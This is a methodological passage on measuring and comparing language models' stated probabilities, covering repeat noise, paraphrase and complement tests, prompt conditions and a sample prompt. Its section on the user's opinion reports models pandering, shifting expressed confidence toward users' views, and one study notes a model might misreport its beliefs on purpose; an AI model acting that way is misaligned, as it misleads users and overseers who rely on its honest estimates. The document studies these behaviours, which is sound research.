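Each pair appears 54 times. If a model always picks the same claim, the best-fitting difference in strength is infinite, so Yang added half a win to each side. If one pair is fitted alone, a model that prefers $j$ in 40 of 54 comparisons gets a difference of $\ln(40.5/14.5) \approx 1.0$, and one that always prefers $j$ gets $\ln(54.5/0.5) \approx 4.7$. Adding the same amount to every strength leaves the predictions unchanged, so only differences in strength within one model and one subject have meaning.

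All four models ranked alcohol as the most likely cause of cancer and vaccination as the least likely. On military conflicts, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked an attack by an unnamed state on an unnamed island as the least likely to succeed, while the other three ranked an attack by China on Taiwan last. Choices can thus show that models order claims differently, but not how far apart a model's probabilities are. If two models always pick the likelier claim, one that assigns two claims probabilities of 51% and 49% gets the same difference in strength as one that assigns them 99% and 1%.

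Some of Yang's phrasings also need the equivalence check. One says that China "would achieve decisive success against Taiwan in a 2028 contingency", and another begins "If a contingency between China and Taiwan occurred in 2028". A model might read the first as requiring that a conflict happens, while the second only assumes one. When comparing this conflict with one between Turkey and Cyprus, a model that included the chance of war in its probabilities could reverse its ranking between phrasings without changing its assessment of either army.

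### Several estimates in one reply

Researchers can ask one model for several estimates and average them to try to reduce noise. Jhang tested a format in which the model writes five probabilities with weights that add up to one. One question described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model wrote 2% when asked for a single number. In a separate call, it wrote 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average was 1.925%, close to its single estimate.

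The model writes each of the five numbers after reading those before it, so they are not independent samples, and their spread cannot replace repeat noise measured over separate calls. In one set of experiments, asking for weights also made the answers worse. It raised the average error by 2.75 points on problems about updating a probability and by 2.05 points on problems that described the same facts as successes or failures, and it widened the gap between the answers to those two descriptions by 3.88 points. Weighting the estimates in a given reply, instead of averaging them equally, changed each of these figures by less than 0.07 points, so the answers got worse because the request changed what the models wrote, not because of how the estimates were combined.

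The effect also differs between models. In another of Jhang's experiments, the prompt disclosed that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the correct answer was near 100%. The five-estimate format increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about 10.7 points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4.2. Changing the format could therefore shift these two models' answers by nearly 15 points relative to each other on the same questions.

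Putting several claims into one prompt causes a related problem, because each answer then depends on the other claims. A person cannot be more likely to be both a truck driver and a birdwatcher than to be a truck driver. When Jhang asked for such probabilities in one call, four models gave the combined claim a probability 2 to 3 points lower, relative to its less likely part, than when each claim had its own call. Seeing the claims together may have made the answers more consistent with this rule, but using one call per claim avoids the dependence.

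### Whether the written number predicts other answers

Written probabilities are precise and easy to collect, but they would be of little interest if they had no connection with anything else a model does. In the broadest test of this connection, Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged from a patient's record whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly belong to the opposing side, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

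Each case had 16 separate prompts, all run at temperature 1. One asked for a probability, one for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", one for the range containing the probability, and one for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 used the bets, thresholds and error costs described above, each at four levels.

1. Assume that the model has a single hidden number $z$ for each case, between 0 and 1, which stands for its degree of belief.
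2. Assume that the written probability varies around $z$, with $z$ as its average.
3. Assume that each decision to act becomes more likely as $z$ rises, along a curve with its own position and steepness.
4. Fit the curves on 80% of the cases, using a fifth of these to decide when to stop.
5. In the remaining cases, estimate $z$ from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others.

The curve in the third step uses log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$:

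$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{act})}{1-\Pr(\text{act})} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The steepness $\beta$ distinguishes a consistent model from an erratic one. In an invented example, two models both have an even chance of screening a patient when $z$ is 20%. With $\beta = 4$, the chance of screening is about 4% when $z$ is 10% and about 90% when $z$ is 30%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the chances are about 40% and 57%, so the model's belief has little effect on its decision.

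For the most capable models, a single hidden number predicted the other answers well, putting 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models' answers were much harder to predict.

Smolin and Wilder then estimated $z$ from the written probability alone. In the best models, this recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance obtained from all the other answers. For example, if the other answers ordered 92% of pairs correctly, the written probability would order about 88% correctly. For weak models, the written probability was a considerably poorer summary of the other answers.

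This is good evidence that a strong model's written number contains most of the information behind its decisions, but weaker evidence that 70% means the same thing in two models. A model that always wrote a probability ten points too high would still rank its cases correctly, and the fitted curves would absorb most of the shift. The threshold prompts are more informative about whether the numbers are comparable. GPT-5.6 Terra switched decisions close to the probability stated in the prompt, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B switched further from it. A researcher who compares strong and weak models should therefore add some threshold prompts to check that each model's decisions match the probabilities it states.

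In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and drew five probabilities after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation within a case (an intraclass correlation near 0.5). To measure repeat noise properly, a researcher therefore has to rerun the whole prompt, including the reasoning.

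Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using four medical tasks and four model settings: GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each task had 200 cases. For each case, they asked the model for a probability in one conversation and a diagnosis in another, so that neither answer could influence the other, and they repeated this five times. The model could decline to diagnose.

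If a model's stated probability reflects all its information about a patient, its diagnosis should not help predict the disease any further. Suppose a model states 30% for a hundred patients and diagnoses the disease in twenty of them. If the disease is more common among those twenty than among the other eighty, the model's diagnoses used information that its stated probabilities did not reflect. Yamin and colleagues found such extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the amount was usually modest. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5–6% for the other three settings.

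Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the choices shift consistently in one direction as the stated probability rises. The choices clearly did so in nine combinations. In six, the data were compatible with no shift at some points, and in one, Llama on fever in children, the choices shifted in the wrong direction. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that even a model that passed both tests might be misreporting on purpose. Still, the two studies together support using the written number as the main format for comparing strong models, although they are not fully independent because Wilder worked on both.

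### Conditions to hold equal

Two models can face different tasks even when they receive the same sentence and answer format. A study needs to match seven conditions across models, or at least report them in the results.

- **System prompt.** This is a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message. Consumer apps add their own, and Jhang could not fully observe those that the providers' command-line tools supplied. A developer interface with one short system prompt for all models gives more control.
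- **Date.** The prompt should state it, and the researcher should make all the calls within a few days.
- **Search access.** One model with web search and one without have different evidence. Even two models that both search may find different pages.
- **Evidence supplied.** Every model should receive the same text in the same order, since a user's apparent opinion or the framing of the evidence can also change the answer.
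- **Reasoning effort.** Many models let the user choose how long they reason. "Medium" at one company need not match "medium" at another, so it is safer to treat each setting as a separate model, as Jhang did with the low and high settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asking for an explanation made most models steadier but widened the differences between them.
- **Temperature.** Default settings differ between companies. Where a model does not allow a change, the researcher should record that and avoid treating its spread of answers as directly comparable.
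- **Refusals.** A refusal is not a probability of 50%. If one model declines the most contentious claims and the researcher drops them, the remaining claims may show too much agreement.

Unreadable replies need the same care as refusals. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which a model gave usable answers to all 16 prompts. This retained every case for GPT-5.6 Terra but only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, so the two models' Werewolf results are partly based on different games. Even one missing item can change a result. In one of Jhang's tests, a difference of 1.64 points between formats was statistically significant with 89 items. When the missing item was restored with the least favourable values filled in, the difference fell to 1.14 points and was no longer significant.

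Researchers cannot equalize the models' training cutoffs, the dates at which their training data end, so different cutoffs can produce a real disagreement, as in the earlier example of a newer model whose training data include news of layoffs. Suppose that without this news both models would give a rise in unemployment a 40% chance, and that both would treat the layoffs as three times as likely if a rise were coming than if it were not. The newer model's odds go from 2:3 to 2:1, and it writes 67%. To test whether missing information explains the gap, the researcher can run the comparison twice, once without evidence and once with a report of the layoffs in both prompts. If the older model now also writes 67%, the disagreement came from the missing news. If the gap stays, the models either adjust their probabilities differently in response to the news or differ in some other piece of information.

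### A sample prompt and record sheet

The following prompt elicits a written probability for a proposition about the railway line from the previous section. The line's name and the reports are invented. The system prompt for every model is "Follow the instructions in the message."

> Today is 7 October 2026. Do not search the web or use other tools. Base your answer on what you know and on the evidence below.
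>
> Claim: The Northgate line will carry its first fare-paying passengers by the end of 2027.
>
> Count the claim as true if at least one person who has paid a fare travels on any part of the line before midnight, local time, on 31 December 2027. Otherwise count it as false. The operator's service records are the deciding source.
>
> Evidence: In March 2026 the transport authority expected test trains to start in January 2027. In September 2026 it moved the start to June 2027 and reported that workers had laid 80% of the track.
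>
> How likely is the claim to be true? Explain your reasoning in at most 150 words. Finish with a line that contains only the word "Probability", a colon and a number from 0 to 100, where 0 means certainly false, 50 means as likely true as false, and 100 means certainly true. You may use decimals. If you decline to give a number, write "none" in its place.

To test a paraphrase, the researcher replaces only the sentence after "Claim". The spelled-out conditions keep the proposition fixed, but they may also make the models less sensitive to the claim's wording than in ordinary use.

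The researcher fills in one record for every call, including calls that produce no number.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and wording | Northgate opening, original wording |
| Answer format | Written number, 0 to 100 |
| Model and version | Model A, version of August 2026 |
| Training cutoff stated by the company | January 2026 |
| Access | Developer interface |
| Date and time of the call | 7 October 2026, 14:05 UTC |
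| System prompt | "Follow the instructions in the message." |
| Search and tools | Off |
| Evidence supplied | Transport authority reports, March and September 2026 |
| Reasoning effort | Medium |
| Temperature | 1 (fixed by the company) |
| Run | 3 |
| Full reply | Saved as a text file |
| Result | Number, refusal or unreadable: number |
| Stated probability | 35% |

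## Testing how far wording moves a single model

Suppose a researcher sends a model the Northgate claim from the sample prompt and gets 35%, then sends an exact paraphrase and gets 43%. The difference could be a wording effect or repeat noise. The researcher has to find out which before comparing this model with another, because either would also change the gap between the two models' numbers.

### Measuring repeat noise first

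Suppose the model's answers to one fixed prompt have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 8 points, so that roughly two-thirds of them fall within 8 points of their average. If the answers follow a bell curve, two of them differ on average by

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13 \times 8 \approx 9 \text{ points}$$

A gap of eight points is therefore quite ordinary even if the paraphrase has no effect at all.

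Averaging $n$ repeated answers reduces the standard deviation of the noise from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the noise takes four times as many calls.

| Runs of each wording | Average gap between the two wordings when wording has no effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points |
| 20 | 2.0 points |
| 80 | 1.0 point |

Even with 20 runs of each wording, a model whose stated probabilities don't depend on wording will seem to have a wording effect of about 2 points. This is because the researcher records the absolute gap between wordings, so random errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

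Squaring the gap makes it possible to subtract this noise. If $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ are the averages over $n$ runs of each wording, and $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the averages that endless runs would give, then the expected squared gap is

$$E\left[(\bar X - \bar Y)^2\right] = (\mu_X - \mu_Y)^2 + \frac{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2}{n}$$

The last term is entirely noise. Caspar Oesterheld, who has tested how consistently models rate reworded texts, estimates the two variances from the repeated answers and subtracts that term. Suppose each Northgate wording is run 20 times, and the answers average 35% for one and 40% for the other, with a standard deviation of 8 points for both. The squared gap is 25 and the noise term is $(8^2 + 8^2)/20 = 6.4$. Subtracting leaves 18.6, and its square root gives a corrected gap of 4.3 points, compared with the raw gap of 5.

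If the averages had been 35% and 37%, the corrected value would have been $4 - 6.4 = -2.4$. A squared effect cannot be negative, but an estimate of it can be when the noise happens to be smaller than usual. In a study of many claims, the researcher should keep the negative values, average them with the rest, and only then take a square root. Replacing negative values with zero would push the average up again. Oesterheld knows of no formula that removes the bias from the absolute gap, and so uses squared gaps.

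Noise measured on one claim is a poor guide to the noise on another. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (January 2024), Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 for the probability of events such as rain in England on a randomly chosen day in 2025. They sent each prompt five times at temperature 1. The answers varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale and least when it was near 0 or 1, and the larger models varied less than the smaller ones. A model that varies by 8 points around 50% may vary by only 1 or 2 around 97%, so noise needs to be measured separately for each claim.

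One paraphrase is also too few, since a particular sentence may have an unusual effect. Suppose the researcher tries four exact paraphrases of the Northgate claim, 20 times each, and the averages are 35%, 40%, 33% and 36%. Their variance is 8.7. Subtracting the noise variance of each average, $64/20 = 3.2$, leaves 5.5, so the standard deviation between wordings is about 2.3 points. Unlike the 5-point gap between the first two sentences, this figure describes how far wording typically moves the model on this claim.

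### The paraphrase check and its penalty

Paleka and colleagues score the gap between a model's probabilities for two equivalent questions, $p$ and $q$, by how much a trader could earn from it. They treat the probabilities as prices set by an automated market maker, a program that accepts every trade and moves its price in response. Under the rule they use, a trader who moves the price of a claim from $p$ to $r$ gains $\log r - \log p$ if the claim is true and $\log(1-r) - \log(1-p)$ if it is false. One of these amounts is always negative, so a trader in a single market risks a loss.

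With two equivalent questions, the trader can avoid the risk. Both questions must have the same answer, so the trader moves both prices to the same value $r$. The combined profit is

$$\log\frac{r^2}{pq} \ \text{ if the claim is true,} \qquad \log\frac{(1-r)^2}{(1-p)(1-q)} \ \text{ if it is false}$$

Raising $r$ increases the profit in the true case and lowers it in the false case. The trader is sure of only the smaller of the two, and this guaranteed profit is largest when they are equal:

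$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \sqrt{\frac{pq}{(1-p)(1-q)}}, \quad \text{so} \quad r = \frac{\sqrt{pq}}{\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}}$$

Putting this $r$ back into either expression gives the guaranteed profit, which is the model's penalty:

$$V(p,q) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\right)$$

For example, if the model gives 70% to one wording and 40% to the other, the trader moves both prices to 55.5% and earns 0.095 whether the proposition is true or false. The penalty is zero only if the two probabilities are equal.

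The same nine-point gap gets a larger penalty near the ends of the scale. For 50% against 59%, the square roots are 0.5431 and 0.4528, their sum is 0.9959, and the penalty is about 0.008. For 1% against 10%, the square roots are 0.0316 and 0.9439, their sum is 0.9756, and the penalty is about 0.050, six times as large. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, compared with about 1.4 for going from 50% to 59%.

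Paleka and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent if its penalty is at least 0.01, roughly the penalty for giving 50% for one wording and 60% for the other. In their results from December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was inconsistent on 56% of paraphrase pairs built from prediction-market questions and 53% of those built from news articles. GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent on 27% of the news pairs.

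It is unclear how much of this came from wording, because Paleka and colleagues left measuring each model's own variability to future work. The effect of wording could be a good deal smaller than the failure rates suggest. If a model's answers to both wordings average 50% with a standard deviation of 8 points, two single answers will be at least 10 points apart in about 38% of pairs, and those pairs would fail even though wording had no effect.

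The average penalties are more informative than the failure rates. The same invented model would have an average penalty of about 0.013, the same average that Paleka and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini on paraphrases. Repeat noise alone could therefore explain GPT-4o-mini's result, although nobody measured how noisy that model was. The averages for o1-mini were 0.06 and 0.07. For answers around 50%, noise would need a standard deviation of 17 to 19 points to produce those averages, which is a lot for a single prompt. Less noise would be enough if many answers were near 0% or 100%. Both models are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. But anyone who runs the check on a current model faces the same ambiguity unless they repeat each prompt.

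Averaging over paraphrases makes a model more consistent without making it much more accurate. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that answers 50% to every question passes the paraphrase check perfectly even though its answers don't help predict outcomes. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that replaces GPT-4o-mini's answer with the trader's price $r$, which is the average of the two answers on the log-odds scale. They then applied the same step to the new forecaster, up to four times, which brings in paraphrases of paraphrases. The share of failing pairs fell from 27% to 3%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), improved only from 0.185 to 0.175.

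Studies that collect only labels, not probabilities, can miss most of the movement that the penalty measures. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) put 200 opinion questions, with five paraphrases each, to five older models, which could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". In the three steadiest models, about 90% of answers matched the most common answer to the same question. But a model's confidence can change greatly while its answer stays "Yes", and a model that answers "Yes" to almost everything will look steady whatever the questions mean. Alhetelah and Ahmad also corrected for matches that would occur by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.67 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.31.

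Some of the changed answers may also have been right. One original question is whether higher education should be free of cost to students, and one paraphrase of it is about attending university without paying tuition fees. Someone could support abolishing fees and still expect students to pay for their books and rent. A person who checked the pair for a separating situation would have classed it as a near-paraphrase.

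### The complement test

A paraphrase check misses any bias that affects every wording of a claim equally. If a model tends to agree with whatever claim it reads, it will also agree with the paraphrase, and the two probabilities will match. The complement test can detect this bias. The researcher asks about a claim in one call and its negation in another, then checks whether the two stated probabilities add up to one.

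Paleka and colleagues scored such pairs with the penalty derived above, after replacing $q$ with one minus the probability of the opposite claim. o1-mini failed on 58% and 52% of pairs in its two sets of questions, and GPT-4o-mini failed on 43% of pairs from the news questions. These rates also include repeat noise. GPT-4o-mini failed noticeably more often on opposites than on paraphrases of the news questions, so noise is unlikely to fully explain its failures. When Paleka and colleagues applied their averaging step four times to pairs of opposites, GPT-4o-mini's share of failures fell to 9%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201.

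Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, apply a stricter version of the complement test to simulations in which many copies of a model stand for people in a social network. In each round, an agent (a simulated person) reads its own previous probability for a claim and its neighbours' probabilities, then states a new one. To reverse the claim properly, Imel and Qi also had to subtract each of these probabilities from 100%. If an agent gave the claim 70% and its neighbours gave it 20% and 80%, the reversed prompt lists the agent's probability as 30% and its neighbours' as 80% and 20%. The factual evidence stays the same.

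They tested three small open models: Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. On 2,304 agent states taken from a running simulation, Qwen's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to 1.18 on average. A model would reach that sum if it gave the Northgate claim 35% and "The Northgate line will carry no fare-paying passengers by the end of 2027" 83%. Qwen's sums also exceeded one on 48 real claims that fact-checkers had investigated. That result is less clean because some of the negated claims differ from the originals in tense or in words such as "may", so not all the pairs are exact opposites.

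Imel and Qi therefore built 24 miniature worlds with exactly two possible outcomes each. In one, a token is either red or blue, and the claims are "the token is red" and "the token is blue". Neither sentence contains a "not", so difficulty with negation cannot explain a failure. All three models still failed. Each claim also had a paraphrase, so Imel and Qi could compare the two kinds of inconsistency on the same material. The gap between one and the sum of the two claims' probabilities was two to ten times as large as the change a paraphrase produced.

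This comparison is the strongest reason for testing models with both reversed and paraphrased claims, because a researcher who had tested these models only with paraphrases would have concluded that wording hardly mattered. Imel and Qi caution that reversing a claim and paraphrasing it may not be equally difficult tasks, but the reason a stated probability changes matters little to someone who wants to use it.

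Repeat noise affects the complement test too, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence. Imel and Qi give the example of a model that answers 20% or 80% at random, with equal probability, to both a claim and its opposite. Its average for each is 50%, so the averages add up to one, but single pairs add up to 0.4, 1 or 1.6 and differ from one by 0.3 on average. The researcher should therefore average the repeats for each claim before adding. The distance of that sum from one is still biased upward, but the squared correction removes the bias if $1 - \bar Y$ replaces $\bar Y$.

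When a model's answers feed into its later prompts, the inconsistency can carry forward. Imel and Qi ran pairs of simulated populations that started as mirror images, one with the claim and one with its opposite. They would have stayed that way if wording made no difference, but for each of the three models, the populations no longer mirrored each other after five rounds.

A researcher can make a model pass the complement test by averaging its answer to a claim with 100% minus its answer to the opposite claim. In the Northgate illustration, the average of 35% and $100\% - 83\% = 17\%$ is 26%. If the model adds the same number of points to every claim, the bias cancels and 26% is the better estimate. In the experiments, the averaged answer had a lower squared error than the mean squared error of the two wordings. By the last round, however, it was more accurate than the better wording in only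 one of the three models, which suggests that the two wordings did not contribute equal errors.

The test also misses some biases. Zhu and Griffiths explain models' incoherent answers with a theory from human psychology, in which each judgment is pulled towards the middle of the scale. If a model moves every probability halfway to 50%, a 90% claim becomes 70% and its 10% opposite becomes 30%, so the sum is still one. The theory can account for errors on other combinations of claims, but a symmetric pull can't account for Qwen's total of 1.18.

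### What small models leave unknown about large ones

Imel and Qi tested three models with three to four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), using compressed versions that fit on an ordinary computer. Their study does not show whether a leading model's answers would add up to 1.18, 1.02 or 0.95. In Zhu and Griffiths's 2024 experiments, larger models came closer to coherence than smaller ones, but none was fully coherent, and those models are now obsolete.

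Evidence from newer models is indirect. Oesterheld took critiques on philosophical and other conceptual subjects, made 398 lightly reworded copies, and checked each by hand. Each model then rated the originals and the copies 20 to 40 times. Oesterheld divided the corrected squared gap between the ratings of originals and copies by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole collection, so that a model could not appear consistent by giving everything about the same score.

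Across 32 models, those that made more errors in ranking the critiques also tended to be less consistent, with a correlation of 0.38. This excludes one Qwen model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it reduces the correlation to 0.19, which could easily be chance, although the rank correlation stays at about 0.35. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models, so capability does not reliably indicate insensitivity to wording, or the reverse. A colleague who reposted the experiment reported that consistency improved more clearly with capability for pairs such as "Which of A or B is more Y?" and "Which of A or B is less Y?", but gave no figures. These results come from ratings and choices, which may behave differently from stated probabilities.

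*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026), whose main results appear below, offers another hint. The study used GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash as judges to read a text and estimate how probable its author considered a claim. As a check, the judges scored the same texts against 40 claims and their opposites, and the sum of the two estimates differed from one by only 0.029 on average. The judges had an easier task than Imel and Qi's agents, since the texts already expressed an opinion. Still, the result shows that newer models can treat a claim and its opposite almost symmetrically in at least one setting. Testing a particular model for this symmetry takes only two prompts per claim and some repeats.

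### When added words carry information

Paraphrasing a proposition or stating its opposite is supposed to give the model no new information, so any inconsistency is a fault. Other experiments add words that indicate a source, single out part of the evidence or reveal what the user thinks. In these experiments, a change in the stated probability is a fault only if the added words give the model no good reason to change it.

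*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) varied the phrase used to introduce new evidence to a model. Suppose a model knows that the ground is wet and passers-by are holding umbrellas, and has to judge whether it has rained. It then learns that there is a water-splashing festival nearby, which makes rain less likely. Jhang introduced such evidence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

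The experiment used 240 everyday situations, each with one sentence that makes a conclusion more likely and one that makes it less likely. Jhang measured how far the model's probability moved in the right direction:

$$s = \frac{(P_{\text{up}} - P_0) + (P_0 - P_{\text{down}})}{2} = \frac{P_{\text{up}} - P_{\text{down}}}{2}$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability before the new sentence, and $P_{\text{up}}$ and $P_{\text{down}}$ are the probabilities after the strengthening and the weakening sentence. The starting probability cancels, so if a model goes to 80% after the strengthening sentence and 30% after the weakening one, $s$ is 25 points regardless of $P_0$.

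Jhang tested 15 configurations, meaning models with particular settings and means of access. They included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning. New evidence moved the answers by 16.1 to 28.9 points in the right direction. In 13 configurations, the wording "Someone said that" reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points. For gpt-oss-120b, the reduction was 0.9 points, which could be chance. Qwen3.5-4B's answers moved 0.64 points more with the hearsay wording. The smaller effects are hard to measure precisely. On the same 120 situations, Jhang measured a reduction of 3.78 points for Qwen3 through an online service and 1.67 points on a local computer.

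A model may properly take the words "Someone said that" into account, because people can be wrong. If a model thinks there is an 80% chance that the speaker is reliable, and would otherwise ignore the sentence, a movement of 25 points should shrink to about 20. The collection of situations records only the right direction of movement, not its right size, so we can't tell whether the models discounted hearsay too much or too little.

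Jhang also found that hearsay more often moved the probability in the wrong direction, at least in the seven configurations of the original study and its first extension. Doubt about the speaker doesn't explain this, because a person who hears an unreliable rumour may ignore it but has no reason to become more confident of the opposite, unless they suspect the speaker of lying. These reversals are therefore better evidence of a fault than the fact that hearsay moved the probability less.

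In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) wrote 54,756 questions that mix several kinds of added words. They gave these questions, which cover 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and robotics, to nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered "Yes" or "No", chose an option, or gave instructions to a simulated robot, so the results concern answers, not stated probabilities. In one legal case, a person wants to sue a large chain whose local shop has closed, but doesn't know which office to name in the claim. The right category for this problem is "courts", but "consumer" is a tempting wrong choice.

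The simplest questions only name a category, as in "Is this a courts question?" or "This is not a courts question, correct?" Neither wording contains evidence about the case. A model that answers "Yes" to both has contradicted itself, much as Qwen did when its two probabilities added up to more than one.

More elaborate questions single out a detail of the case. For example, a model might be asked whether the case is a consumer question "given the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently". The model has already read about the store, so the detail should not count as new evidence, but it does suggest what the questioner considers important, and a cautious reader might give that some weight.

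Other questions in *Framing QA* change the proposition. The correct answer to "Is this a courts question, based on the user asking how to file the action?" is "Yes". For the same case, the correct answer is "No" if the question instead ends with "based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently". The reason is evidently part of what the model has to judge. A model should therefore change its answer between these two questions, so they cannot test sensitivity to wording.

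Kim and colleagues report that a model can have high average accuracy and still almost never answer every version of a question correctly. This standard is demanding because each case with yes-or-no questions has at least 54 of them. A model with a 95% chance of answering each one correctly, and with independent errors, would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases. A score near zero therefore shows that some wording will lead the model to a wrong answer, which matters to a patient or client who happens to choose that wording, but it doesn't show that wording usually makes a large difference.

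### The user's opinion

Botas and colleagues measured how far a model's expressed confidence follows the user's, which they call pandering. For each of 349 claims, such as the claim that daily social media use raises adolescents' anxiety and depression scores by a certain amount, language models wrote 32 prompts that expressed different degrees of belief or doubt. The researchers sent the resulting 11,172 prompts to 18 models from eight companies. The two judges read each prompt and each reply and estimated the probability that its writer seemed to give the claim.

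For each model and claim, Botas and colleagues fitted a line on the log-odds scale:

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{v}{1-v}$$

Here $v$ is the user's apparent probability and $c$ is the one expressed in the reply. The intercept $\alpha$ accounts for some claims being more plausible than others. The Pander Score is the average slope $\beta$ multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that replies do not follow the user's opinion, and a score of 100 would mean that they follow it completely.

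In ordinary conversation, scores for the companies' current flagship models ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A model with a score of 28 that expresses 50% to a user who also seems to be at 50% would express about 65% to a user who seems to be at 90%. When the user gave an instruction that assumed the claim was true, the flagships scored between 17 and 70, and even Claude Fable 5 scored 19.

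Whether this movement is a fault depends on how much evidence the user's opinion provides. A doctor's opinion about a patient the model has never examined is good evidence, but a stranger's opinion on a question that researchers have studied for years is very weak evidence. Botas and colleagues chose claims of the second kind, told the models that wrote the prompts not to include new evidence, and dropped any prompt in which either judge detected some. The judges flagged 0.6% and 1.5% of the prompts, and they often disagreed about which ones. A little evidence may have remained, but probably not enough to justify a movement from 50% to 65%.

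The high scores for instructions are harder to interpret, since someone who asks for a speech in favour of a claim wants a speech that supports it. Botas and colleagues tried to exclude such requests by keeping only the prompts for which two further judges were at least 90% certain that the truth of the claim mattered, for example because the user's own goals depended on it. A model that accepts a false assumption without comment in those cases fails the user, though the line between helping with a task and endorsing its premise is partly a matter of judgment.

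The score depends on wording. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the prompts, and in conversation every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on those by GPT-5.4-mini. The order of the tested models barely changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single score. The scores may not apply directly to stated probabilities, because a model could write "70%" to every user and still sound more encouraging to those who already believe the claim. When comparing stated probabilities, it is safest to leave the user's opinion out of the prompt.

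### Evidence that ordinary rewording does little

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, reports that a model's probabilities stay largely stable under paraphrase when they are appropriately grouped by meaning. Dixon multiplies token probabilities to get the probability of each whole phrase, then adds up the probabilities of phrases that share a meaning. In one illustration, a model gives 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation" after a prompt about a patient, and 0.20 and 0.40 after a reworded prompt. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for an urgent response is 0.60 both times.

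The method then converts these totals into probabilities for the possible states of affairs, using cases with known probabilities. Dixon tested it with two language models, on simulated cases and on descriptions of market conditions compiled from Federal Reserve data. The resulting probabilities were largely stable under paraphrase and more accurate than those the same models wrote.

This is good evidence that much of the movement between paraphrases can be superficial, a matter of which synonym the model prefers. It is weaker evidence about stated probabilities, because written percentages contain no phrases to group and the method needs access to token probabilities. The conversion step may also remove some of the variation that a plain comparison would show.

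Decisions can also be stable under rewording, at least in strong models. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment with bets, thresholds and error costs, GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions were largely stable, while weaker models' were not. One strong model is little evidence for a general rule, and Jhang's results with hearsay show that current models still respond to how evidence reaches them.

The order of the evidence mattered in Dixon's experiments even where paraphrasing did not. Two dated reports about the Northgate line contain the same information in either order, so a change in the answer is the same kind of fault as a wording effect. Keeping the order fixed prevents it from adding variation but keeps whatever bias that order has. With two reports, the researcher can easily run half of the repeats in each order and see whether the averages differ. Six reports have 720 possible orders, so the researcher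 has to draw a random sample of orders and use the same sample for every wording.

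## Choosing a measure of agreement

After repeating each prompt and averaging over paraphrases, a researcher has one probability per model for each claim and can then measure how well two models' probabilities agree. The usual measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data because they measure different kinds of agreement. In this invented example, three models assign probabilities to the same five claims, and these probabilities vary negligibly when a prompt is repeated.

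| Claim | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | 70% | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 90% | 70% | 25% |

All three models put the claims in the same order. B stays closer to 50% than A does, and C considers every claim improbable.

### Distance in points and in odds

The simplest measure is the mean absolute difference, which is how many percentage points apart two models are on a typical claim. If one model gives $x_i$ and the other $y_i$ on claim $i$, and there are $n$ claims, it is

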